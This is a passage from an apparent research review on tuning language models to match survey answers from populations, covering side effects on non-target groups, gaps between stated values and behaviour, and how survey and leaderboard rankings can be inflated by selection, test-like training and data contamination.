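The overall test for side effects did not detect this. Across the 58 personas that were not targets, the average error rose by 0.019, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.325 after correction for multiple tests). The test checks only whether the average change differs from zero, and the Slovak gains cancelled much of the Chinese loss.

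Bielik had matched Chinese personas best before training, so a moderate rise in their error appears as a 50.2 percent increase. The average error over all 63 personas also rose, as did the worst error, although the three countries' errors ended up closer together, which might count as progress to someone who cared only about equal treatment of countries. After training, the five worst-matched personas were all Chinese and over 50. The error for Chinese men over 65 with little education more than tripled, to 0.439, higher than the error for any of the American targets before training.

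Czolgowski and Iyasele take the gain on an unseen religion question as evidence that Bielik had learned how these Americans think. They also describe the effect of training as a general upward shift in the answers, and this explanation fits the results better. The 12 American personas outside the training set did not improve on average. Six got better and six got worse. An upward shift makes the answers more accurate where the model had underestimated how religious people are, but less accurate for China, where 52 percent of respondents chose 1.

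When Bielik was tuned only on data from Americans, its answers as a Chinese person changed too. One suggested explanation is that low-rank adaptation can't confine a correction to one group, but the choice of training data seems at least as likely a cause, because nothing in the training penalised those changes. Cao and colleagues used the same technique on 46 countries at once, and their models came to depend more on the country named in the prompt.

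The same procedure failed on Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its worst-matched personas were Chinese, because it answered 7 or 8 for people who mostly chose the bottom of the scale. After it was trained on their answers to other questions, its error rose for four of the five targets and was unchanged for the fifth, an average increase of 13.9 percent. The error rose by 27.6 percent for the other Chinese personas and fell by 13.5 percent for the American ones. The rise for the targets was not significant after correction, but a test with only five personas could easily miss a real effect.

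Qwen's training loss fell from 1.13 to 0.36, so the model learned the training answers but got worse on the question that mattered. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that its small size or earlier safety training caused this, but their design can't separate the two. Perhaps the model learned which numbers these people tend to pick on other scales, regardless of what the numbers mean.

These results all come from one question, chosen because the three countries differ so much on it. A general shift in the answers would do less harm on a question where the countries agree. The study also used a single prompt and based some personas on as few as ten respondents. It is good evidence that an average can hide large transfers of error between groups, but it gives little idea of how often this happens.

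### When one value moves others

Tuning towards one value may also change a model's answers about others. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) proposed two ways to measure this, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition and hedonism. Their dataset has 29,568 short examples in which someone's action in an everyday scene expresses or suppresses a value. Four models judged such actions before and after a prompt steered them towards or away from one value.

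The first measure divides the average change in another value $w$ by the size of the change in the target value $v$:

$$\tilde\delta_v(w)=\frac{\text{average change in }w}{\left|\text{average change in }v\right|}.$$

If steering raises a model's score for security by 0.20 and lowers its score for self-direction by 0.10, dividing the second change by the first gives −0.5. A developer can use this ratio to compare the side effects of strong and weak interventions.

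The second measure, the tax itself, is based on correlations between changes in different values across scenes, and is high when the values tend to move together. Chen and Shen report that interventions with similar gains can have quite different taxes, but the evidence is thin. Over 48 combinations of model, value and prompt, the change in the target ranged from −0.18 to 0.83, while the tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. Their formula would give at least 1 if it included each value's correlation with itself, so the reported figures presumably exclude those correlations. A tax of 0.12 would then mean a typical correlation of only 0.04 between the changes in two different values.

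They also trained Qwen3-4B to give less weight to power, and write that DPO produced a similar or larger gain than supervised training, but with a much higher tax. The comparison is weak because supervised training hardly moved the target. Its best gain was 0.029, compared with 0.125 for DPO.

The first measure is more useful for survey tuning. If training made a model more religious by the same amount in every scene, that change would not correlate with anything, so it would not show up in the tax. Bielik's upward shift was roughly of this kind. But neither measure distinguishes harmful changes from welcome ones. People who care more about security often care more about tradition too, so a model that moved on both might match a real population better.

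### Figures to report beside the average

Each kind of damage requires a different additional figure, and each figure has a weakness of its own.

| Possible damage | Figure that would expose it | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives typical answers and knows little about individuals | Accuracy compared with each country's modal answer | The comparison is too generous if the modal answers come from the test data |
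| Disagreement within a country disappears | Dispersion retention for each country and question | Random answers raise it |
| Error moves to another group | Change in error for every group, and the highest error of any group | Small groups have noisy errors |
| Answers on other subjects change | Average change on each subject, divided by the change in the target | Some subjects ought to move together |

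Dispersion retention is best read alongside the Wasserstein distance. If the spread recovers while the distance stays the same or grows, the added variety is probably noise. Low retention matters little on questions where nearly everyone agrees, such as the importance of family. Every model Ziaei tested lost most of the spread on that question, but the spread was very small to begin with.

Before training, developers should choose which groups they will check for harm. With 63 personas, a few will get worse by chance, so anyone who looks for harm afterwards will find some. It is much harder to attribute the result to chance when 20 of 23 Chinese personas get worse. Czolgowski and Iyasele found this only because they also tested personas they were not trying to help.

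## Whether survey training changes behaviour outside the questionnaire

Most of the tests described so far ask the model survey questions, but users rarely do. Users ask, for example, whether to lend money to a friend, or have the model pick out abusive comments on a website. If survey training aligns a model with a population in a way that matters to these users, the model's answers to such requests should change too.

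Testing behaviour outside the questionnaire is the strongest check on a survey-matching score, because memorising questions, becoming familiar with surveys or getting better at predicting a group's answers should not affect how a model judges a quarrel. Behavioural tests have errors too, but they are unlikely to be the same errors as a questionnaire's.

### Lowering one value at a time

*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, by Shangrui Nie and colleagues, is the most direct test. They trained models to rate one value lower than before, then looked for the same change in other tasks. They did not try to match any population.

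They started from 594 short first-person descriptions of Schwartz's ten basic values. One description of achievement, for example, is about setting high standards and working hard to meet them. The training went as follows:

1. They put the descriptions into differently worded survey questions that ask for a rating from 1 to 6, which gave 16,000 examples.
2. They recorded the rating that the untrained model usually gave each description.
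3. They chose one value, changed the ratings of its descriptions to 1, and left the ratings for the other nine values as they were.
4. They trained the model on these ratings with low-rank adaptation, and repeated the process for each of the ten values.

A control model was trained on the same questions with the ratings unchanged. It had just as much practice with the survey format, so any difference between it and the other models should come from the lowered value.

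The experiment used three small open models: Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The training worked by the usual standard of held-out questions. On descriptions kept out of training, the rating of the target value fell by an average of 2.26, 2.39 and 2.57 points respectively, while the ratings of the other values moved by only 0.18 to 0.56 points.

### Verdicts on Reddit disputes

For the behavioural test, Nie and colleagues used posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value most at stake and the verdicts that people strongly and weakly committed to that value would give. In one example, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A person who cares a lot about security should find the refusal reasonable, while a person who cares less should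 side with the friend. Two people checked 290 of the posts and rated the value labels 4.10 out of 5 on average and the verdict labels 4.38.

The models chose between three verdicts: the poster is at fault, is not at fault, or neither. If $\Delta p$ is the difference between the trained model's probability for a verdict and the control's, the score for each post is

$$\text{gain}=\Delta p_{\text{low}}-\Delta p_{\text{high}}+0.5\,\Delta p_{\text{other}},$$

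where "low" and "high" are the verdicts expected from people with a low and a high commitment to the value. The average gains were 5.08 percent for Falcon3, 10.58 percent for Llama and 18.50 percent for Qwen. These figures are easy to misread as the share of verdicts that changed. A model that moves 10 points of probability from the "high" verdict to the "low" one scores 20 percent, so Qwen's average is equivalent to moving about nine points and Falcon3's to moving two and a half.

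For each of the seven values with enough posts, the table shows the fall in the rating on held-out descriptions (in points) and the gain on the Reddit posts (in percent).

| Value lowered | Falcon3: rating fall | Falcon3: gain | Llama: rating fall | Llama: gain | Qwen: rating fall | Qwen: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1.84 | 12.51 | 2.37 | 25.62 | 2.96 | 8.72 |
| Achievement | 3.02 | 13.66 | 3.30 | 19.21 | 2.60 | 39.58 |
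| Power | 1.50 | −0.87 | 1.57 | 7.43 | 1.86 | 5.35 |
| Security | 2.76 | 10.64 | 3.07 | 12.35 | 2.99 | 60.66 |
| Conformity | 2.32 | −3.58 | 1.88 | −2.39 | 3.13 | −3.04 |
| Benevolence | 2.58 | 3.48 | 3.57 | 9.04 | 3.53 | 13.98 |
| Universalism | 3.22 | 3.62 | 2.66 | 8.17 | 3.32 | 14.55 |

For five of the seven values, training shifted the verdicts in the intended direction in all three models. The training data contained only ratings of one-sentence statements, while the verdicts concerned long, messy disputes, so this is evidence that survey training can change behaviour outside surveys.

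The size of the shift is much less predictable. Security alone accounts for more than half of Qwen's average, and without it Qwen would score 9.5 percent, slightly below Llama. The fall in the survey rating also predicts the gain poorly. Across the seven values, the correlation between the two is about 0.3 for Falcon3, 0.4 for Llama and zero for Qwen. Seven values are too few for a precise estimate, but no one could have predicted from the survey results alone which values would carry over.

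Raising a value worked less well than lowering it. When the researchers set the target ratings to 6 instead of 1, the average shift in the intended direction was only 0.61 percent for Falcon3, 3.61 percent for Llama and 2.11 percent for Qwen. The models already rated most values highly, so their ratings had little room to rise. A developer who wanted to match a more traditional country would often need to raise values, so the main results may overstate how well the training would work for that purpose.

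### Conformity and the wording of the descriptions

Conformity is the clearest failure. The models' conformity ratings on new descriptions fell by 1.88 to 3.13 points, but none of the models shifted its verdicts as intended, and on average the verdicts moved slightly the wrong way. If the third verdict earns no partial credit, Falcon3 shows a small shift in the right direction (1.69 percent), but the other two models still do not. Under either scoring, the models passed a held-out survey test but failed the behavioural one, so the result for conformity meets the working test for a Goodhart effect.

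Nie and colleagues suspected that the wording of the conformity descriptions was responsible. About three-quarters of them contained words such as "follow", "obey" and "rules", and only a fifth contained words for active choices, such as "choose" or "pursue". For most other values the pattern was roughly the reverse. The models may have learned to give low ratings to sentences about restraint, a habit that would have little bearing on how they judge who is right in a family argument.

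To check, they had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity descriptions as things a person actively does, and trained the models again. The gains became positive in all three models, at 3.55 percent for Falcon3, 2.81 percent for Llama and 2.03 percent for Qwen. They also turned the active descriptions of self-direction, benevolence and universalism into static ones, and the gains shrank in every model. Qwen's gain for universalism fell from 14.55 percent to −11.76 percent.

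The effect appears in both directions, so wording is very probably part of the explanation. It may not be the whole explanation, since the rewritten conformity descriptions still produced only small gains. Rewriting can also change the meaning. In one example, a sentence about setting one's own goals became one about the importance of having clear goals, which is no longer quite about self-direction.

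The finding is a problem for survey fine-tuning in general, because many World Values Survey questions are closer to the static wording than to the active one. They ask how important religion is or how much the respondent trusts a neighbour, but seldom what the respondent would do. Nobody has run the rewriting experiment on such questions, but training on them may carry over less well than training on Nie and colleagues' descriptions, which were mostly about everyday conduct.

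### Behaviour in text games

A smaller experiment used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which the model picks its next action from a numbered list. The model is prompted to complete achievements and collect as many points as it can. Models trained to give achievement a low rating scored lower than the control, by 9.55 points for Falcon3, 3.08 for Llama and 7.30 for Qwen. They also committed fewer ethical violations.

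Training against power had no such consistent effect. On the games' measure of power-seeking, Falcon3's score fell by 1.69, Qwen's did not change, and Llama's rose by 5.45. Nie and colleagues note that the survey descriptions were about legitimate authority, wealth and recognition, while the games record harmful ways of gaining power. So a survey and a behavioural test may measure different things even when they use the same word for a value. The game scores of Falcon3 and Llama also fell after training against power, by 5.20 and 2.21 points, which suggests that some of the fall after achievement training was a side effect of changing any value.

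In both the games and the Reddit test, the models chose from a fixed list, so it is unknown whether the shifts would persist in open-ended advice.

### Ten cultures and offensive language

Nie and colleagues used artificial targets, whereas Adilazuarda and colleagues trained on the answers of real populations, taking the survey data and rewordings from CultureLLM. They used low-rank adaptation to train a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, for each of ten cultures. The Spanish adapter, for example, used answers from Argentina and Mexico.

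The researchers tested how well the models could identify offensive text, using 68,607 examples from 59 datasets in the languages of the ten cultures. They scored the models by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 100. They did not measure how well the trained models matched the survey, so the results can show whether training helped with the task, but not whether survey scores and task performance diverged.

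Training did not help much. The base version of Llama 3.1 improved its average F1 from 23.8 to 27.2, but it also gave fewer unusable replies, which could account for much of the gain. The instruction-tuned version's average F1 fell from 30.0 to 28.0, though the paper also gives 29.6 for the same setting. Its share of unusable replies fell from 21.2 to 10.8 percent, so the usable ones were probably less accurate than before. The scores of Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 fell by about a point.

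One comparison suggests that what the models learned had little to do with any particular culture. The instruction-tuned Llama scored 34.6 with a single adapter trained on all ten cultures, well above the 28.0 it averaged with adapters specific to each culture.

### Measuring cultural distinctiveness

If survey training taught a model a culture's values, the Korean adapter should do best on Korean texts and the Greek adapter on Greek ones. Adilazuarda and colleagues turned this idea into a cultural distinctiveness score. Let $M_{ij}$ be the F1 of the adapter for culture $i$ on texts from culture $j$. For $n$ cultures, the score is

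$$D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{ii}}{\max_j M_{ji}}.$$

For each culture's set of texts, the formula divides the F1 of that culture's own adapter by the highest F1 of any adapter. The average of these ratios is 1 if every adapter scores highest on its own culture's texts.

The instruction-tuned Llama scored 0.76. The matching adapter was the best only on the Chinese and Spanish texts. The Spanish adapter was the best on eight of the ten sets of texts, including the Arabic, Bengali and German ones. The Arabic adapter came second to last on Arabic texts, with less than half the Spanish adapter's F1.

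In the researchers' full results, a randomly chosen adapter for another culture averages 0.72, compared with 0.76 for the right culture's adapter. The advantage of using the right adapter was therefore about 0.04, and it existed for only four of the ten cultures.

High scores are also ambiguous, because ten identical adapters would tie for first place on every set of texts and score a perfect 1. Qwen2.5 scored 0.92, which could mean either that its adapters had learned different cultures or that training had barely changed the model. Comparing the home adapter with the average of the others would avoid this problem.

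Adilazuarda and colleagues then added written descriptions of cultural norms to the training data. These came from NormAd, a collection of etiquette rules and short stories with questions about whether someone behaved acceptably. Llama's distinctiveness rose to 0.89, and its F1 rose from 29.6 to 40.9. Training on the norms alone gave 0.85 and 38.4, so the survey answers contributed little. For the other two models, adding norms raised distinctiveness by only 0.02 and hardly changed F1. Adding Wikipedia articles as well brought Llama's distinctiveness back down to 0.76.

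The comparison with written norms fits Nie and colleagues' result, since models seem to learn more about conduct from stories about it than from ratings of attitudes. However, the evidence against survey training is weaker than it looks, because recognising insults may depend more on knowing a language than on sharing its speakers' values. There is also some evidence in favour of survey training. In *AlignCultura* (2026), which tests whether answers are helpful, harmless and honest in a cultural setting, CultureLLM averaged 47.7 percent, 5 to 7 points ahead of general open models. That test compared different finished models, not the same model before and after survey training, so something other than survey training may explain the lead.

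### Stated values and chosen actions

Survey training would be more promising if a model's answers about its values normally matched its actions. Several studies have compared the two in models without survey training.

*Knowing But Not Doing* has one of the best designs because it gave models and people the same tests. Ten models and 47 Americans filled in a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values, then chose between four actions in dilemmas from Reddit about subjects such as work, money and family. Each action expressed a different value, so the choices produced a second profile of each participant on the same ten values. The average correlation between the two profiles was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

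The questionnaire does not predict people's choices very well either, so its poor predictions of models' conduct do not necessarily make it unsuitable for models in particular. For the same reason, a perfect copy of a population's survey answers could differ from how that population behaves.

The models chose almost identical actions, with correlations of 0.99 or more between every pair of models, but their questionnaire answers varied more. Some of the differences between models on the questionnaire therefore did not appear in their choices.

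Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, came closer to ordinary use than multiple-choice actions, which are still a kind of test. They turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 requests for advice and told 25 models to reply in their own words but commit to one course of action. Another model then sorted the replies. To compare the advice with self-reports, they used only dilemmas on which people were divided, so that a model could not simply follow an obvious norm.

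The 25 models' self-ratings for impulsiveness often failed to predict which of them would give more impulsive advice. All of the models also rated themselves in the lower half of the scale, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch, because a rating on a seven-point scale and a share of recommendations have no common midpoint. The study tested traits such as empathy and assertiveness, so its results may not hold for opinions on religion or politics.

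Agreement measures can also exaggerate the gap between the values a model states and the actions it chooses. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models about 56 values in 12 countries and 11 areas of life, then had them choose between an action that fitted each value and one that opposed it. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, had an average F1 of 0.564, yet its stated value and chosen action conflicted in 15.5 percent of cases. F1 was low because it counted only the values the model rejected, and the model rejected few. For several models, the gap was wider in African and Asian countries than in Europe and North America.

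The strongest counter-evidence comes from a study that asked more specific questions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models what they intended to do in a particular task, such as a card game with risky choices, and then gave them the task. On three tasks, the average correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.40, about as high as in people. Broad personality questions predicted almost nothing. As in the rewriting experiment, questions about particular actions were more informative than questions about general attitudes.

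Much of this agreement depended on the model's earlier answers still being in its context. When the task came in a separate conversation, the correlation collapsed for sycophancy (going along with others' opinions), though it persisted for some other behaviour. Giving the model a persona made its self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not make its behaviour match them. This is a problem for anyone who tunes a model on surveys, because users will not give it a questionnaire before asking for advice.

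The gap persists in more recent models. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, as they carried out everyday tasks. The models' descriptions of their own habits, such as whether they ask clarifying questions, matched their most common behaviour on about half of 23 points.

### What a trained score can still tell

None of these studies rules out that survey training changes conduct, and Nie and colleagues showed that it can. But training raises the survey score whether or not conduct changes, so a high score after training is not good evidence of alignment.

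Suppose that, among untuned models, 60 percent of those whose behaviour fits a population's values score high on the survey, and 20 percent of the rest do. A high score then triples the odds that a model's behaviour fits. Now suppose developers train all the models on the survey, and 95 percent of each group score high. A high score no longer changes the odds, even if training has improved the behaviour of many of the models.

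Knowing how a model was trained can help predict its behaviour. In Nie and colleagues' Reddit test, five of seven values carried over in all three models, so someone who knew only that a developer had lowered a model's ratings for benevolence could reasonably expect its verdicts to shift a little. This expectation is based on the Reddit test and would be the same without a reported survey score. It applies only to similar models and similarly worded descriptions.

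Even when the score for a trained value does not move, the training may have changed the model's behaviour. Falcon3's ratings for hedonism did not fall on new descriptions, but its verdicts on disputes about pleasure and enjoyment shifted by 8.13 percent in the intended direction. That result comes from only 20 posts.

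## Choosing and ranking models by survey scores

A developer can raise a survey-matching score without further training. It usually has several versions of a model, called checkpoints, saved at different stages or trained on slightly different data. It can test them all on a survey and release the one that scores best. It can also keep one model, try different prompts, answer formats and measures of closeness, and report the combination that makes the model look best. Either way, the reported score is the highest of many, so it tends to overstate the match with the population, as in the example of the 100 candidates. Readers who see only that score can't tell how many attempts the developer made.

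### When the test setup decides the winner

In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) measured how much these choices matter. Libovický gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared their answers with those of people in six countries. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, so that each conversation could count as one respondent.

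Libovický varied the prompt and the decoding method. The prompt asked either for a number alone or for step-by-step reasoning followed by a number. Decoding was either greedy, which always takes the most probable next token and so gives the same answers every time, or by sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

The study also used two common measures of closeness. The mean squared difference compares only the average answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence compares whole distributions. The table gives the mean squared difference from American respondents for questions in English (lower is closer). The last column shows which model came closest by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

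| Setup | Llama 3 | Mistral | EuroLLM | Qwen 2.5 | Closest by Kullback-Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number only, greedy | 0.098 | 0.094 | 0.165 | 0.082 | Qwen 2.5 |
| Number only, sampled | 0.073 | 0.041 | 0.059 | 0.074 | EuroLLM |
| Reasoning first, greedy | 0.088 | 0.188 | 0.130 | 0.199 | Qwen 2.5 |
| Reasoning first, sampled | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.062 | Mistral |

Each of the four models comes first in at least one of the eight combinations of setup and measure, so the developer of any of them could truthfully report that its model matched Americans best.

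For comparison, Americans and Britons differ by 0.009 on the same questions, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069. Mistral with reasoning and sampling is about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to one another, but with greedy decoding and the same prompt, it is much further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians.

Libovický recommends reasoning prompts with at least 100 samples. The mean squared difference took about 100 samples to settle, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence took several hundred. Most earlier studies had used between one and ten. Sampling brought all four models closer to the American averages under both prompts. Prompting for reasoning is less neutral than sampling, since it raised EuroLLM's difference with sampled answers from 0.059 to 0.125. Any standard setup will favour some models, but if the field fixes the setup in advance, developers can't each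 pick their own.

The choice of measure matters less than the paper's abstract suggests. The correlation between the two measures was 0.47 over all models, languages and countries, or 0.72 when calculated on ranks, though the abstract calls it weak. It was 0.83 for Mistral and really weak only for Llama 3, at 0.28. The two measures can still give opposite results. With number-only prompts, sampling brought Llama 3's average answers closer to the American ones but raised the divergence from 1.71 to 2.99.

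### Whether the answers hang together

Both measures treat each question separately, as do nearly all survey-matching scores. Suppose half of a population thinks religion should play a larger role in society, and half thinks mothers of young children should stay at home. If 40 percent of people hold both views and 40 percent hold neither, the correlation between the answers is 0.6. A model that answers each question by tossing a coin would match both distributions perfectly, even though the correlation between its answers would be zero.

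Libovický's self-correlation distance tests for this. For every pair of questions $i$ and $j$, it takes the correlation $r_{ij}$ between the answers, across people for the survey and across conversations for the model. It then compares the two tables of correlations:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(r^{\text{model}}_{ij}-r^{\text{human}}_{ij}\right)^2}.$$

The published values are too small for this plain formula with 143 questions, so Libovický must have rescaled them, but they can still be compared with one another. Distances between pairs of the six countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Distances between the sampled models and Americans ranged from 1.17 to 2.13 when the questions were in English.

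Mistral's best setup looks worse on this measure. With sampling in both cases, moving from number-only answers to reasoning cut its mean squared difference from 0.041 to 0.022 but raised its self-correlation distance from 1.17 to 1.62. Its answers had become too strongly correlated, as if each simulated respondent had simpler and more consistent views than real people do. Choosing the prompt by mean squared difference would have produced a Goodhart effect by the working test, even without training the model.

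For Llama 3 and Mistral, setups with a better mean squared difference tended to have a worse self-correlation distance, but this was not the case for EuroLLM or Qwen. Part of every model's distance may also be noise, because a correlation estimated from 100 conversations has a typical random error of about 0.1, compared with 0.02 for one estimated from the 2,596 Americans in the survey. On average, this noise can only increase the distance.

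### Rankings on World Values Survey data

*WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) was an early benchmark for ranking models on survey data, built from the 2017–2022 wave of the World Values Survey. It has 239 questions about values and more than 21 million examples, each pairing a respondent's background and a question with that person's answer. Zhao and colleagues split the data by respondent rather than by question, so every test question also appears in the training set, with answers from up to 65,294 other people. A model trained on that set could learn how people in each country answer the test questions.

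In their own comparison, Zhao and colleagues tested four models, now long out of date, on 36 questions. They counted the questions on which a model's normalised Wasserstein distance from the human answers was below 0.2. GPT-3.5 Turbo met this threshold on 75.0 percent of questions and Mixtral, a French open model, on 72.2 percent, a lead of one question. With a threshold of 0.1, the lead was six questions. The two smallest models did worse than a uniform guess. Zhao and colleagues plotted the results for a range of thresholds, which helps guard against picking a flattering one.

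*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) ranked eight newer models on 144 questions from the same wave, asking each model to state percentages. OpenAI's GPT-5 came first, with an average score of 0.862 across 66 countries and regions, where 1 is a perfect match. For China and Germany, the paper gives every model's score under six prompts. There were three versions, which named no country, named the country, or added five real answer distributions from that country, and each version was given in English and in the local language.

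GPT-5 came first in 11 of these 12 cases, so its lead doesn't seem to depend on the prompt, but the order of the models below it does. For China, Llama 3 ranked third with the plain English prompt and sixth with the Chinese prompt that included real distributions, while DeepSeek-V3 rose from seventh to fourth. Switching to the local language improved the score in over 82 percent of 240 comparisons, a better result for local-language prompting than Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found. Prompt language is therefore another setting that a developer could tune.

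Liu and colleagues also checked whether shuffling the options or changing the examples affected their results, and found correlations of at least 0.966 between the old and new scores. These correlations are across countries within a single model, so they show that a model keeps matching the same countries best, but not that the ranking of models would stay the same.

### Models that cluster near a global average

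A model can score well for a typical country even if it gives much the same answers for every country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models on Hofstede's 24-question survey. The models answered as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. Their answers stayed close to the middle of nearly all six of Hofstede's dimensions, whichever country the prompt named. India had the smallest error, but only because its real scores are close to the global average.

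To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues divided a country's distance from the global average by the model's error:

$$\text{deviation ratio}=\frac{\text{average distance of the country from the global average}}{\text{average distance of the model from the country}}.$$

Both distances are averages over the six dimensions. For a program that gave the global average for every country, the two distances would be equal, so it would always score exactly 1. That score is therefore a useful baseline, though the paper doesn't use it as one. The models scored 1.99 for the United States, between 1.02 and 1.13 for Germany, Japan, India and Spain, and below 1 for the other 15 countries. So for three-quarters of the countries, the models did worse than a program that ignored the country.

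Some of that error may come from the arbitrary constants in Hofstede's formulas. But Liu and colleagues found something similar when they compared full answer distributions with those of a newer model, DeepSeek-R1. For most countries, the average of all countries' answers was closer to the country's own answers than DeepSeek-R1's answers were.

The correction also changes what a ranking of models measures. Suppose one country lies 20 points from the global average and another lies 5. A model with errors of 10 and 4 points on these countries has an average error of 7, lower than the 7.5 of a model with errors of 5 and 10. But the second model scores higher on the deviation ratio, 2.25 against 1.63, because it does well on the unusual country. Ranking by the ratio instead of plain error therefore favors models that capture what sets a country apart over models that are close to most people.

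The top three models ranked the same under plain error and the new measure from Sukiennik and colleagues, while the next six changed order. GLM-4, a small model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, came first. Sukiennik and colleagues also work at Tsinghua, but GLM-4 led on plain error too, so their measure did not create its lead.

### Private testing on general leaderboards

These survey rankings come from academic papers. If governments or companies began buying models based on them, developers would have a reason to compete on them. The best evidence for this forecast is an analogy with leaderboards that rank models on general ability.

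On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could test many versions there privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they also tested the effect directly by submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. That gap is well within the margin of error, so a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck.

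How much luck selection adds depends on how similar the candidates are. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, model the scores of $k$ private versions as normally distributed with correlation $\rho$. If all the versions are equally good and the noise in each score has standard deviation $\sigma$, the best score will on average be too high by

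$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;e_k,$$

where $e_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent standard normal draws, about 2.0 for 27 versions. In one family of closely related models, Yang and Chen measured a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the test items, but only 0.46 for the score that decided the ranking. The first figure implies an inflation of 0.6 standard deviations and the second 1.5.

Many leads are too small to be reliable, even without private testing. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another general ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant.

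Both problems should carry over to surveys, since survey scores are noisy too and a developer can keep the best of several versions. Selection would be easier with surveys because the questions and human answers are public, so a developer can calculate its own score as often as it likes without anyone else knowing. Companies needed votes from Chatbot Arena's visitors to get a score, so its organisers could in principle limit private tests or publish every result, as Singh and colleagues recommend.

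### Training for the kind of test

Singh and colleagues also trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. On a test made from Arena questions, the version trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of comparisons against a Llama model, while the version trained on 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent. Scores on MMLU, an independent multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9 percent.

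Training on test-like material can distort a ranking even if no developer trains on the test's own questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to mention adding such material to early training. For the same amount of computing, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Once every model had received the same additional training on similar tasks, both gaps shrank to half a point.

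Much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU seems to have come from skill with the multiple-choice format. Newer models had no clear lead on two other tests, which scored the probability a model assigned to each answer without listing the options. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions with lettered options, the newer models had a large lead.

Training on multiple-choice exams very likely affects scores on survey tests too, because most of these tests also use lettered or numbered options. A model could therefore rise in a survey ranking because its developer had trained it on school exams. But exam questions have correct answers, and practice at choosing one confidently could hurt a model on questions that divide the public.

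### Survey results in the training data

Developers may also train on the surveys by accident. The World Values Survey publishes its questionnaires and data, and academic papers, news reports and benchmarks such as WorldValuesBench repeat them. Training text from the internet may include the questions, the national results or both.

A model that has seen only a survey's questions may recognise that it is taking a survey, while one that has seen the results can recall, for example, what share of Egyptians chose a given option. When the task is to predict a group's answers, such recall is real knowledge, and it may satisfy a user who wants published figures. But it would make the model look better at forecasting than it is, because recall doesn't help with questions that no institute has asked or countries that none has surveyed.

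In the most direct test so far, Han and colleagues found that the 21 models they studied had often memorized the wording of psychological questionnaires, as well as the rules for scoring them. But the researchers tested only English items and did not check whether the models had memorized how any population had answered. For population surveys, a researcher could ask models for the exact response percentages in little-discussed countries, then see whether the models are more accurate for published waves than for new fieldwork.

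Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the 2017–2022 wave better than the two waves before it. They suggest that this is because the people who rate models' answers during training hold present-day opinions, and because recent online text is more plentiful. Contamination, in which models are exposed to the latest survey results, would produce the same pattern, and the study's design can't separate these explanations.

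Outsiders can rarely settle the matter by looking at the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that most models have no public figures on how much their training data overlap with the tests used to evaluate them.

### If every developer prepares equally

If every developer tunes for the survey, all the scores will be too high, but the best model may still rank first. In the same way, a university entrance exam can rank applicants who have all practised for it.

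There is good evidence for this argument on general benchmarks. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models the same training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. Without this training, the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52, according to a summary by Zhang (2026), so two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 76 percent of the time. With the training, agreement rose sharply. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect on two mathematics tests, using a method that needs no training data.

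For surveys, the argument works only if all the models are prepared equally. Developers who prepare in private will not all do the same amount, and a tester can impose equal training only on models that outsiders can train. A ranking of equally prepared models shows which one learns best from survey data, which is what a pollster who plans to fine-tune a model needs to know. It provides little evidence about which model's default answers were closest to a population's, because the training may have replaced those answers.

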